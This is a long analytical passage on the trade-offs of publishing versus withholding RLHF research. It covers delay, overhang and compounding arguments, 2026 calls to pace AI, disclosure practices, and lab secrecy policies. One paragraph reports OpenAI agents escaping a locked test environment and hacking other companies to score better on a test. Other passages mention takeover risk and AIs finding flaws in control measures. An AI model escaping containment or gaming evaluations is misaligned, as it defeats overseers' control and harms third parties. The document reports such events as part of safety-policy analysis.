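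To take an invented example, suppose that a rival would need 12 months of experiments to rediscover a result at today's efficiency, that its computing budget stays the same, and that AI systems double the efficiency of its experiments every three months. It will finish after T months, where

(3 / ln 2) · (2^(T/3) − 1) = 12

and T is just under six. A secret that used to last a year would last half as long.

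The real effect could be much smaller. Experiments are only part of research, and studies of human raters also have to wait for people to give their ratings. The strongest models may also be available only to the laboratory that built them. That laboratory could then rediscover other people's secrets quickly, while its own would last longer. If a small safety group kept an RLHF result private, it would then most delay the laboratory's competitors without those models.

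### Christiano's overhang argument

Even if a team can delay others, the delay may not help. Christiano argues that avoiding RLHF would at best create an overhang, meaning unused potential that builds up during the delay and may later lead to rapid progress.

He first argues that without RLHF, companies and governments would go on underestimating what language models can do, so they would invest less and progress would be slower for a while. When they discovered their mistake, progress would speed up abruptly. Low spending on training would likewise leave room for a sudden increase later. He would much rather the first training runs able to produce transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because developers who are already spending heavily cannot easily spend ten times as much the following year.

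He then argues that speeding up AI today brings powerful AI forward by a smaller amount. If AI looks a year more advanced today than it otherwise would, he finds it plausible that powerful AI arrives only half a year sooner. Building chip factories, training researchers and developing useful products all take time, and an impressive chatbot speeds them up by less than a year. He thinks a lack of RLHF is a particularly bad thing to have holding back progress, because companies could fix it so quickly later.

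The last premise is that time is worth more when AI is closer to being dangerous. Researchers can then study real examples of reward hacking and deception, and governments have something concrete to respond to. Christiano thinks most of the safety community's early work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe.

Let c be the share of time that comes back later, and m the value of a later day compared with a day now. Speeding up progress by one day then changes the value of the remaining time by

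c · m − 1

measured in present days. Christiano's example has c at 0.5 and m at 2, which gives exactly zero. The table shows the result of a ten-day speedup under other assumptions.

| Share of time that comes back (c) | A later day is worth two | A later day is worth four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.2 | −6 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +10 |
| 0.9 | +8 | +26 |

Nobody has measured c or m. In a discussion of AI agents later in 2023, Christiano said he was sympathetic to values of c from 0 to 0.9. He also pointed out that c must average zero over all kinds of progress, because if everything moved one day faster, powerful AI would arrive exactly one day sooner. It should be positive in neglected areas, where faster work later can make up for a delay, and negative in areas that already attract heavy investment. RLHF was neglected in 2018 but is not now, so the argument justifies his early work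 better than it would a similar project today.

Christiano thought faster progress had gone from good on balance to bad sometime around GPT-3, and that it was probably bad in early 2023, though less bad than people who ignored the overhang would think. Shlegeris also had some sympathy with the view that speeding up progress was not clearly bad in 2022.

There is some evidence against Christiano's argument that time lost to a large advance is regained because progress then slows. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology, told him about unpublished and very preliminary work on past advances in AI and other fields, in which a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. AI progress also didn't slow down after ChatGPT, and it sped up in 2024. This doesn't refute him, because progress might have been faster still after a later start, but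 his case rests on reasoning about bottlenecks and has no clear historical example.

### Do small accelerations compound?

In a February 2023 reply to Christiano, Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, objected to his claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway. It argued that few researchers work at the leading edge of machine learning and that they were under little market pressure before ChatGPT, so something that seems obvious to one of them may not occur to the rest. It also argued that if every alignment researcher assumed someone else would have done the same work, the small amounts by which each sped up AI development would add up.

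Conjecture also argued that a small early advance has large consequences later, because AI progress is roughly exponential for long periods. Its graph showed two rising curves, and the one given a small boost near the start reached a dangerous level years before the other.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, answered that the boost in the graph was not small. It was worth a third to a half of all the time left before catastrophe. He added that if progress really is exponential, compounding makes no difference to timelines. Suppose that capabilities follow

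C(t) = C₀ · e^(kt)

and that a discovery multiplies them by 1 + ε. Every later milestone then arrives earlier by

ln(1 + ε) / k

which does not depend on when the discovery happens or how far away the milestone is. If capabilities double every year, a 1% boost saves about five days, whether it comes 20 years before AGI or two.

Conjecture replied that the graph was only an illustration, and that $2 billion of extra investment growing at 20% a year becomes far more than $2 billion after ten years ($12.4 billion). But if the rest of the field's investment also grows at 20%, the extra money remains the same proportion of the total. The field then reaches each level of investment earlier by the same amount of time, even as the gap in dollars widens, and it is the gap in time that affects how long people have to prepare.

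Another commenter, who worked at OpenAI, agreed with Shah about exponential growth but thought it might be more realistic for the percentage growth rate to rise with capabilities, so that dC/dt = aC². The time left until capabilities become unlimited is then 1/(aC). A 1% boost to capabilities shortens that time by about 1%, which is 72 days if the boost comes with 20 years left and seven days if it comes with two years left. Conjecture's conclusion would be right in this case, at least for early work such as Christiano's. AI systems that help to build better AI systems could produce growth of this kind, although Christiano expects diminishing returns to work against it.

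Conjecture replied to the overhang argument that removing an overhang means discovering capabilities sooner, and that nobody knows which capabilities are safe. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Players of the text game AI Dungeon found this trick in 2020, but it took a few years to become widely known, and Conjecture thought this delay had slowed progress drastically. Christiano disagreed, saying that several people had discovered the trick independently within two months of GPT-3's release, that OpenAI had discussed it even earlier, and that it spread once models were good enough to benefit from it. He also asked what large improvement had come from training models to reason this way.

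OpenAI answered that question with o1 a year and a half later, so Conjecture was right that the trick mattered a lot. Wider knowledge of it in 2020 may not have produced reasoning models much earlier, since o1 also needed a better underlying model and much more reinforcement learning. Independent discovery within two months is good evidence for Christiano's view that simple ideas are hard to keep secret.

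The commenter from OpenAI also said that removing an overhang is clearly good when someone will almost certainly remove it soon anyway and removing it early doesn't attract money or ideas that would otherwise have come later. RLHF arguably met the first condition, but Habryka argues, citing ChatGPT, that it failed the second.

### Speeding up the capabilities that alignment needs

*A note about differential technological development* rejects the common defence that a project advances capabilities but advances alignment more. It argues that alignment needs serial time, meaning time for steps that have to happen one after another and that extra researchers cannot shorten. Suppose, as an invented example, that alignment needs 20 years of such steps and AGI is 21 years away. A project that does a lot of useful engineering but brings AGI two years closer leaves too little time, even if it advances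 alignment much more than capabilities. This objection applies to better RLHF if it brings AGI closer without shortening the longest chain of steps.

A commenter on *a note about differential technological development* doubted that the effect on timelines always matters most. He cared more about the period between people understanding roughly how to build AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of that period might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. Keeping deployed systems close to the limit of what is possible could help lengthen it. This resembles Christiano's overhang argument, with the benefit expressed as a longer final stage.

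By late 2026 the question had become whether to improve AI systems' ability to do alignment research, for example by making them better at philosophy. A critic on LessWrong argued that the skills current models lack for alignment, such as reasoning well where nobody can check the answer, are also missing for AI research in general. Improving them would therefore make AI progress faster, leaving less time for anything that AI labour can't speed up much, such as passing laws. The critic also thought trust would be a bigger obstacle than ability, since a system that flatters its users is a poor choice for research whose results people can't easily verify. The critic cited RLHF as one example of alignment work that accidentally improved general capabilities.

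A researcher who works on making models better at philosophy replied that general techniques improve a model across subjects, but data often helps only with the subject it covers. For example, teaching a model Ainu, a language with very few living speakers, wouldn't make it better at arguing about ethics in English. AI companies also put so much effort into general abilities that an outsider adds little. He was more worried about abilities that companies don't deliberately train but that would help an AI seize power, such as finding flaws in the measures that keep it under control.

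His distinction between techniques and data applies to RLHF. A set of expert judgements on alignment questions mostly improves models on those questions, so publishing it should speed up AI development very little. A better algorithm for learning from judgements of any kind helps every company that uses human feedback. By the same reasoning, those companies are the most likely to find it themselves.

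### What is time worth in 2026?

In 2023 the argument about delay took place mostly among safety researchers, but on 28 July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", saying that society "may need the option to buy time" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories say that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, so people could sign without wanting one immediately.

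A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score better on a test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its model training after the incident, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

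That September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for slower growth in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. In it, he also acknowledged that a leading company accelerates the whole field. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely.

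The waits Amodei proposes are short. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, a delay also reported in Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Replaceability helps to explain why the voluntary wait is shorter than the legal one. DeepSeek demonstrated its first reasoning model 69 days after o1, so a company that waits alone for two or three months may lose its lead to a rival that doesn't wait. If the law makes every company wait, no rival can take the lead that way. Keeping an RLHF result private has the same weakness as a voluntary wait, because it restrains only the people who agree to it.

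Others think much longer delays are necessary. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed when to pause in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The episode's subtitle gives a reason to wait: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." This resembles Christiano's premise that a delay is worth more once people can see how capable AI is.

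Christiano now believes this time has come. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a high risk that AI systems will take control within three years. In an interview that month (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year at about 10%, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that would slow them down. He saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen.

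These warnings fit what Christiano wrote about overhangs in 2023. A delay now can be traded for a more valuable delay later only if there is a later period. If superintelligence may be a year away, c is close to zero for many kinds of progress, and speeding them up loses almost a full day for every day gained. Christiano said in 2023 that progress could be significantly harmful if catastrophically risky AI was very near. This is consistent with his defence of RLHF, which was about work he did before 2021, when he thought such AI was much further off.

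In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano now says that companies should stop improving their methods for pretraining and reinforcement learning until they can protect them from theft. He fears that if a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. Intruders with little skill had recently broken into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, gaining enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. Mowshowitz summarises the proposal as a pause on algorithmic progress while companies work on security and alignment. Christiano thinks that fixing the security would take months, possibly six to twelve. Until then, keeping an improvement to RLHF private can delay only the competitors who are unable or unwilling to steal it.

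## What does safety lose when RLHF results stay private?

The benefits and drawbacks of keeping a result private depend on who keeps it. A company that builds frontier models, the most capable of their time, will use the result to improve its own models. If a non-profit that builds no such models keeps a result private, the result may not improve anyone's models, but it may not make anyone safer either.

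### The same result in two places

Suppose a researcher finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth as many human comparisons, and other groups would need six months to find it themselves.

If the researcher works for a frontier company, the company can train a medical model for $6 million instead of $60 million, at the earlier price of $300 per expert judgement. Its safety team can use the method too. Competitors pay the full price for six months or do without the product. Only one company benefits from the secrecy, which helps safety only if that company is more careful than its rivals and uses its lead well.

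If the researcher works for a small non-profit, the method won't improve any commercial model for six months. But the non-profit can't afford to train a frontier model, so it can't use the method to make one safer. It can try the method on small open models, but its findings will help others only if it shares them. Meanwhile, a company's safety team might drop a project that needs 50,000 expert judgements because it would cost $15 million, when the non-profit's method would have cut the cost to $1.5 million.

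The non-profit could tell the safety team about the method in confidence. That would rescue the project, but the company's product teams might soon hear about the method too, and the result would then be much the same as if the company had discovered it itself.

Secrecy therefore limits capabilities most when the people keeping results private have no frontier model to improve. But many of the main RLHF experiments took place at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both have frontier models.

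### Mistakes and fixes that nobody else sees

Outsiders can't test private results. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving with a reward model in place of human raters. Suppose a company found a similar saving in the same way, told nobody, and relied on it to train a model with a few thousand expert judgements. If the method works less well with tired and inconsistent people, the company might discover this only from how the finished model behaves. A large company can repeat its own experiments, but its staff may share the assumption that caused the mistake.

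Publication has already helped in this way. After Gao and colleagues published their measurements of overoptimisation, other researchers found the same problem in newer training methods, and Aouad and colleagues worked out how the amount of feedback affects it.

When companies don't explain their methods, outsiders can also attribute a model's behavior to the wrong training method. In November 2022 a researcher who posts as janus described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept giving nearly identical answers to the same question, and blamed RLHF. Several people then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model, and janus corrected the post. The observations were still useful, but readers had learned the wrong cause. Such mistakes become more likely as companies' methods move further from the published ones.

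Companies can keep fixes private too. If a company finds that its reward model favours agreement with users' false claims and corrects this without telling anyone, other companies' models will keep agreeing with their users' false claims. Publishing the fix would improve rival products a little but add almost nothing to their models' capabilities.

Keeping RLHF results private deprives newcomers of practical knowledge. Outsiders took years to reproduce Stiennon and colleagues' results even with the paper, the data and some of the code. Someone starting without any of these would have far more to rediscover and would probably choose another subject.

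### What should developers disclose?

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) surveys more than 250 papers. It says that research and product teams already knew about many of RLHF's shortcomings, but that little public work had brought them together. It divides the problems into those that better RLHF could solve and fundamental ones that need another method.

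One fundamental problem is that people judge difficult work badly. In a study that the survey cites, raters with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. Another problem is that a comparison doesn't record how much better one answer is. Suppose answers of type A are always worth 1. Answers of type B are worth 10, but raters notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise consider them worthless. Raters will choose A 60% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices will score A about 0.4 higher, since σ(0.4) is roughly 0.6, so training will favour the worse answers.

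Better methods can solve some of the other problems. In one experiment, people watched flat images of a robotic hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move in front of the object, which looked to the raters like grasping it. Anyone who knew what the raters could see might have predicted this failure, which is a good reason to disclose how raters work.

Casper and colleagues ask developers to report, to the public or to auditors:

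- how they chose and trained the raters, what kind of feedback the raters gave, and how the developers checked its quality
- how they selected the examples that raters judged, and what data they used for pretraining
- the loss function for the reward model, how they handled disagreement between raters, and how well the reward model did in tests
- tests of the finished model, including tests for dangerous abilities such as deceiving people
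- the results of audits, the failures they expect, and their plans for noticing and correcting them

A developer could provide most of this without revealing how to train a better model. For example, a company can tell a regulator that doctors judged its medical answers without explaining how it managed with so few of them. Disclosure is hardest to reconcile with secrecy when it covers how developers select examples, because Asghari and colleagues got much of their saving from choosing informative comparisons. An auditor would want to know whether such a method neglects rare but dangerous requests, but a competitor would want to copy it. Casper and colleagues propose telling auditors privately whenever publication would spread a dangerous capability.

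### How much do companies disclose?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their main models, including several about post-training.

| What companies disclose | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| The abilities they aimed for in post-training | 7 |
| The safety measures they took in post-training | 8 |
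| Which risk each measure addresses | 5 |
| How well the measures work | 3 |
| Enough to repeat the tests of those measures | 0 |

Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI report how well their measures work. These figures probably overstate what outsiders know about RLHF, since a company can list the abilities it trained for without mentioning its raters. Another group of 12 questions covers where training data came from, including what instructions data workers received and what the company paid them. IBM answered all 12 adequately, Anthropic three and OpenAI one.

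The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages are not comparable because 55 of the 100 questions were new, only nine were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues had made some of the others stricter. The questions about training methods are better evidence of a decline because they stayed largely the same. About half the companies described the stages of training and the aim of each, fewer than in earlier years. Meta had reported how many human comparisons it used for Llama 2 but published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *transparency in ai is on the decline*.

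Anthropic and OpenAI each met four of the index's five standards on post-training safety measures, but at most three of its 34 standards on the data, computing and methods behind their models. Someone who wanted to share safety information without spreading capabilities might disclose similar things, but the companies also have commercial reasons to do so. Even with the safety disclosures, outsiders can't repeat the tests.

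The index covers models from the first half of 2025. A newer Partnership on AI survey, described in AIhub's *report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), covers what 13 developers publish about their models' effects after release, so it can't show whether disclosure about post-training has improved since then.

New laws may not change this much. Wan and colleagues say that the European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose little publicly beyond a summary of their training data. The accompanying code of practice only encourages companies to consider publishing the other information they must document. Regulators may therefore learn things about RLHF that outside researchers never see.

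### Leake's case for sharing only with trusted people

In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake argued on LessWrong that people should share ideas about AI only in private, among alignment researchers they trust. Her proposal goes well beyond Shlegeris's advice, which concerned improvements to RLHF. She would also withhold research from frontier companies, because she expects OpenAI, for example, to use whatever it learns to build dangerous AI faster.

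Leake argues that building an aligned superintelligence is much harder than building just any superintelligence, and that far more people and money are devoted to the easier task. The outcome depends on which group finishes first, so researchers should ask whether a result helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. She thinks almost no results do. A small change to an aligned design can make it unaligned, and work that makes AI more helpful will help everyone who uses it, most of whom aren't working on alignment. She also suspects that alignment researchers already have more of the ideas they need than the other group does, in which case publication helps that group more.

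Leake argues that small effects matter because they add up, and that drawing attention to an idea that is already public can still spread it further. She admits that alignment would be harder if researchers published nothing, but thinks the present situation is worse. She also concedes that there is no good system for sharing research privately, and suggests that people keep their ideas to themselves until there is.

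More efficient RLHF fits this argument well, because it helps anyone who trains a model on human judgements. Habryka, replying to a critic of the post, gave another reason for caution. He distinguished models that help with what their users want now from models that are safe when they become powerful. He thinks progress on the first kind mostly makes the world slightly worse, because developers will use it to build dangerous systems faster, and investors don't pay for the risk they impose on everyone else.

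Leo Gao, who led the study of overoptimisation, replied that ideas that greatly advance capabilities are hard to find, and that researchers ignore most ideas anyway. They value evidence about which ideas work. This defends speculative posts well, but it is a poor defence of publishing a tested method that saves 90% of the labels, because such a method comes with evidence that it works. Another commenter, who largely agreed with Gao, made the same exception, advising people to reconsider publishing a training trick once their experiments confirm that it works.

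In another reply, a commenter estimated that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups are equally good, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up capabilities by less than 10%. But if safety researchers stopped publishing and this halved their progress, safety research would slow by 50%.

Suppose that publishing safety research speeds up capabilities by 5%, about half as much as if the same researchers worked on capabilities full-time. Dangerous AI then arrives in about 95% of the time it would otherwise take (1/1.05), so safety researchers complete about 95% as much work before it does. Secrecy is better only if it slows their work by less than about 5%. It would probably slow them more than that, because they couldn't read each other's papers.

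But this is an average, and one unusual result could do much more damage than the rest. A commenter gave RLHF as an example, saying it had turned OpenAI's odd text predictors into a useful product. The estimate's author was sceptical and pointed to Christiano's account of what RLHF had contributed. The calculation also assumes that all safety work goes faster when more people share it. If some steps have to happen one after another, as Leake believes, losing 5% of the time could be worse than it looks.

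### Academia and policy

Leake's critics also pointed out that time is valuable only if people use it well. One said that safety researchers who publish nothing would find it much harder to win over academics, whose support has mattered for policy. A legislator who wants to know whether RLHF makes models safe will ask professors as well as companies, and professors can't assess private results. The same critic noted that visible advances in AI have been one of the main reasons political progress has been possible. Leake's plan might therefore gain time but weaken the efforts that would use it.

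This objection is much stronger against withholding everything than against withholding a few efficiency methods. Politicians can learn that RLHF produces flattering or deceptive models without learning how to run it with fewer labels. But an academic who has never trained a model with a current method may struggle to judge such claims, so even narrow secrecy has some drawbacks.

### What caution costs researchers

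*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* argues against withholding alignment research for fear of speeding up AI. A government ban slows everyone it covers, but when individuals hold back, only people who worry about AI risk slow down. The post adds that anyone who learns how to build an aligned general intelligence will also learn something about how to build a general intelligence. Researchers who avoid every topic that might advance capabilities will therefore avoid some of the most promising work on alignment.

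Secrecy can also stop alignment researchers from discussing their work with each other. The post quotes someone who followed the strict rules of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had stopped publishing most of its research by default. They had feared that if they talked to other alignment researchers about their work, a useful way of thinking would eventually reach OpenAI. They later thought they'd had too little evidence for this and "should have shared more". This is one person's regret, and a commenter pointed out that outsiders can't tell who was right without knowing MIRI's secrets. The secrecy therefore also prevents anyone else from learning from the decision.

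The same commenter accepted many of the post's points but defended deciding case by case whether to publish. If an idea is necessary for building AGI, someone will publish it eventually, and alignment researchers can discuss its consequences then. Waiting to publish a more efficient way to collect comparisons seems reasonable, since companies have strong reasons to look for one. Waiting to publish a finding about how RLHF fails is riskier, because companies may have less reason to publish it and safety researchers may need it sooner. The commenter called these decisions "super annoying and stressful" and did not expect ever to know which were right.

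In reply, the post's author said most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about timelines and thought only about reducing risk. The commenter thought this was confused, because having less time to prepare is one of the risks. A researcher could reasonably ignore an effect of a few minutes on timelines, but not one of several months.

### Who may talk to an outside evaluator?

Sharing RLHF results privately with auditors, as Casper and colleagues suggest, could avoid many of these losses, but only if employees know what they may tell them. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026, which was not about RLHF, showed how difficult that can be to determine.

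The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) recounts that a week later the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied in an open letter that they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak was one of the many co-authors of Casper and colleagues' survey.

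Chan (2026) reports both sides' accounts in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

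Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI had discussed the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

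Both sides accepted that METR should receive some information, since OpenAI had invited it in, but they disagreed about whether the researchers had followed the rules for sharing it. A company can have good reasons for such rules. Details of an incident may reveal weaknesses that an attacker could use, and a company that can't control what evaluators receive may stop inviting them. But OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the researchers broke or what they shared, so outsiders can't judge whether the rules were clear or the punishment was fair.

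Employees who don't know why three colleagues were fired may avoid telling evaluators even harmless things. The report of fear inside OpenAI is the researchers' own account, but fear is a predictable response to an unexplained dismissal. A company that wants to keep its RLHF methods private but still let auditors check them could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before an audit begins, what the auditors may see and who decides in doubtful cases. For instance, the agreement could let auditors examine how the company chose its raters and comparisons but forbid them to share the method.

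## What have laboratories and safety groups published or withheld?

In the first years of RLHF, OpenAI published most of what another laboratory would need to repeat its work. Christiano and colleagues described the method and its settings in 2017. In 2019, OpenAI released the human labels from the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* and code for training a small version of GPT-2 on them. In 2020, it released Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of summaries, as well as some small trained models and code for running them.

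OpenAI had already warned in its April 2018 charter that, although it published most of its AI research, it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Both expectations apply to RLHF, since it is safety research that also improves products. The charter does not give competition as a reason for publishing less.

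### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 the non-profit MIRI went much further. Its director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2018 Update* (2018) that MIRI would keep most results private unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing dangerous work.

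MIRI worked on alignment theory, not RLHF, and Soares thought it very hard to predict where such theory would lead. If MIRI's ideas were like interval arithmetic, he thought it should spread them widely. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound, but it makes no calculation faster. MIRI's ideas might instead be like probability theory, which was central to how researchers discovered modern machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Such ideas might take many years to help capabilities, so Soares wanted to be able to hold results back for a long time.

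RLHF results are easier to sort by whether they help capabilities. A finding that raters favour long answers is closer to interval arithmetic, while a method that needs a tenth of the comparisons helps capabilities immediately. Soares also thought his worry mattered less if AGI was near, because new theory would have little time to affect capabilities. That reasoning doesn't apply to RLHF, since a company can use a better training method in its next model.

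Soares also expected secrecy to help MIRI's own researchers think. They had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. He accepted that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with outsiders on the same problems and called this a real drawback.

In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that MIRI's main non-public research project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory, and he did not mention secrecy. By January 2024 MIRI had decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research. An employee who commented on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* still considered the research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet, but said it had produced essentially nothing.

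The project might also have failed if it had been public, but other researchers would then have learned something from it. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or why it failed, so another group could spend years on the same failed approach. Secrecy may also make it harder to raise money. A commenter on the 2025 fundraiser asked for a list of past projects and their costs, and said that withholding most work was a poor strategy for an organisation seeking money from the public. The employee replied that MIRI preferred donors who would let it try unusual things without justifying each one, and that fear of speeding up AI was not why it published no full list.

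In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), Kwa describes how secrecy affected daily work on a later MIRI project, which he worked on from September 2022. Soares, the project's mentor, kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because they were close to capabilities research. Team members could share their own ideas with outsiders but needed Soares's approval to share his. Since the point of the project was to learn how Soares thought, they often couldn't tell which ideas were his. The prospect of long conversations to sort this out discouraged them from sharing anything.

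When the team finally discussed its work with Buck Shlegeris, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. Besides secrecy, Kwa blames the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and poor communication. He suggests that such a project should work in public until it starts to produce impressive results and then go private. For RLHF, this would mean openly discussing an idea for choosing better comparisons, then keeping the results private if the idea reduced the number of labels needed by 90%, so that competitors would know about the idea but not that it worked.

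### Data from Anthropic, rules from Conjecture

OpenAI released less with InstructGPT than it had with its earlier work. Its early 2022 paper explained the method at length, but the company withheld the comparisons and the models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run or modify a model. Customers could use InstructGPT through OpenAI's servers. A competitor could learn from the paper how to do RLHF but had to hire its own labellers.

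Anthropic shared more data. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which described models with up to 52 billion parameters. They released about 170,000 human comparisons, some recording which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but Anthropic did not release the models' weights.

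Researchers at Stanford soon used Anthropic's data, along with Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons, to test direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method for training on people's choices without a separate reward model. DPO made such training simpler and cheaper for almost everyone who fine-tunes language models. Anthropic had released the data to help safety research, and it probably helped capabilities too.

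Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its best model at the time, in the spring of 2022 and kept it private that year. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company chose to use Claude for safety research before offering it to the public. It began to deploy Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. ChatGPT had helped to narrow that gap, so OpenAI's decision to release it was part of why Anthropic stopped withholding Claude.

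In July 2022 Conjecture, the London company that later criticised Christiano's defence of RLHF, adopted detailed rules for keeping secrets. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) has three levels:

- Secret information is only for people named on a written list.
- Private information is for a looser group, such as everyone at Conjecture or part of the alignment community. Members may not post it on forums or put it in papers.
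- Public information is for anyone, and staff should assume they can never take it back.

Shlegeris's word "privately" could mean either of the first two levels. Conjecture tells staff to avoid the middle level where they can, because its boundaries are vague. Larger groups are also less likely to keep a secret. If each person has an independent 95% chance of keeping it, five people will all keep it 77% of the time, but 30 people will do so only 21% of the time.

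The policy covers any code, technique or theory that trains neural networks faster. It also covers the fact that Conjecture uses, or is interested in, a technique that someone else has published. Competitors would like to know which of the thousands of machine learning papers a capable team found worth using.

Under these rules, a more efficient way to train a reward model would start out secret, like any technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities. Anyone may ask for a project to be secret, and the company's "infohazard coordinator" (its chief executive, Connor Leahy) must justify a refusal. Loosening the restrictions is much harder, because everyone on a secret project must agree before it becomes private. Before it becomes public, they must all agree again and win the approval of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. One cautious colleague could therefore block the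 release of a finding about how reward models fail, even if it would help safety much more than capabilities.

Conjecture's rules are clearer about punishment than OpenAI was in the October 2026 dispute. Deliberate leaks lead to immediate dismissal, even for senior leaders, while honest mistakes normally do not. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate, but must be open about the decision with everyone who knows the secret.

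### GPT-4 and Anthropic's three kinds of research

In March 2023 Anthropic sorted its research projects into three kinds and explained which research it published. Capabilities research makes AI better at any sort of task, and Anthropic said it generally did not publish this work, to avoid speeding up progress. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests how well those methods work and whether models are really aligned.

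Anthropic put RLHF in the second group and defended it as real safety research. It said its later work on AI-written evaluations and on Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, would have been impossible without RLHF. But it counted better reinforcement learning algorithms as capabilities research. A more efficient algorithm for RLHF belongs to both groups, so the categories don't settle whether Anthropic would publish it. A paper on how reward models fail doesn't have this problem, because it is alignment science.

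In practice, Anthropic seems to decide case by case what to publish. A user in the LessWrong thread *What organizations other than Conjecture have esp public* quotes it as saying that it considers no area of research safe to publish as a whole. It weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, and difficult cases get a formal review. Kaplan's post of December 2026 suggests that Anthropic still makes exceptions even for information about capabilities. He published pretraining losses for several Claude models because they bore on a public debate about how to slow AI down, although competitors would find them interesting.

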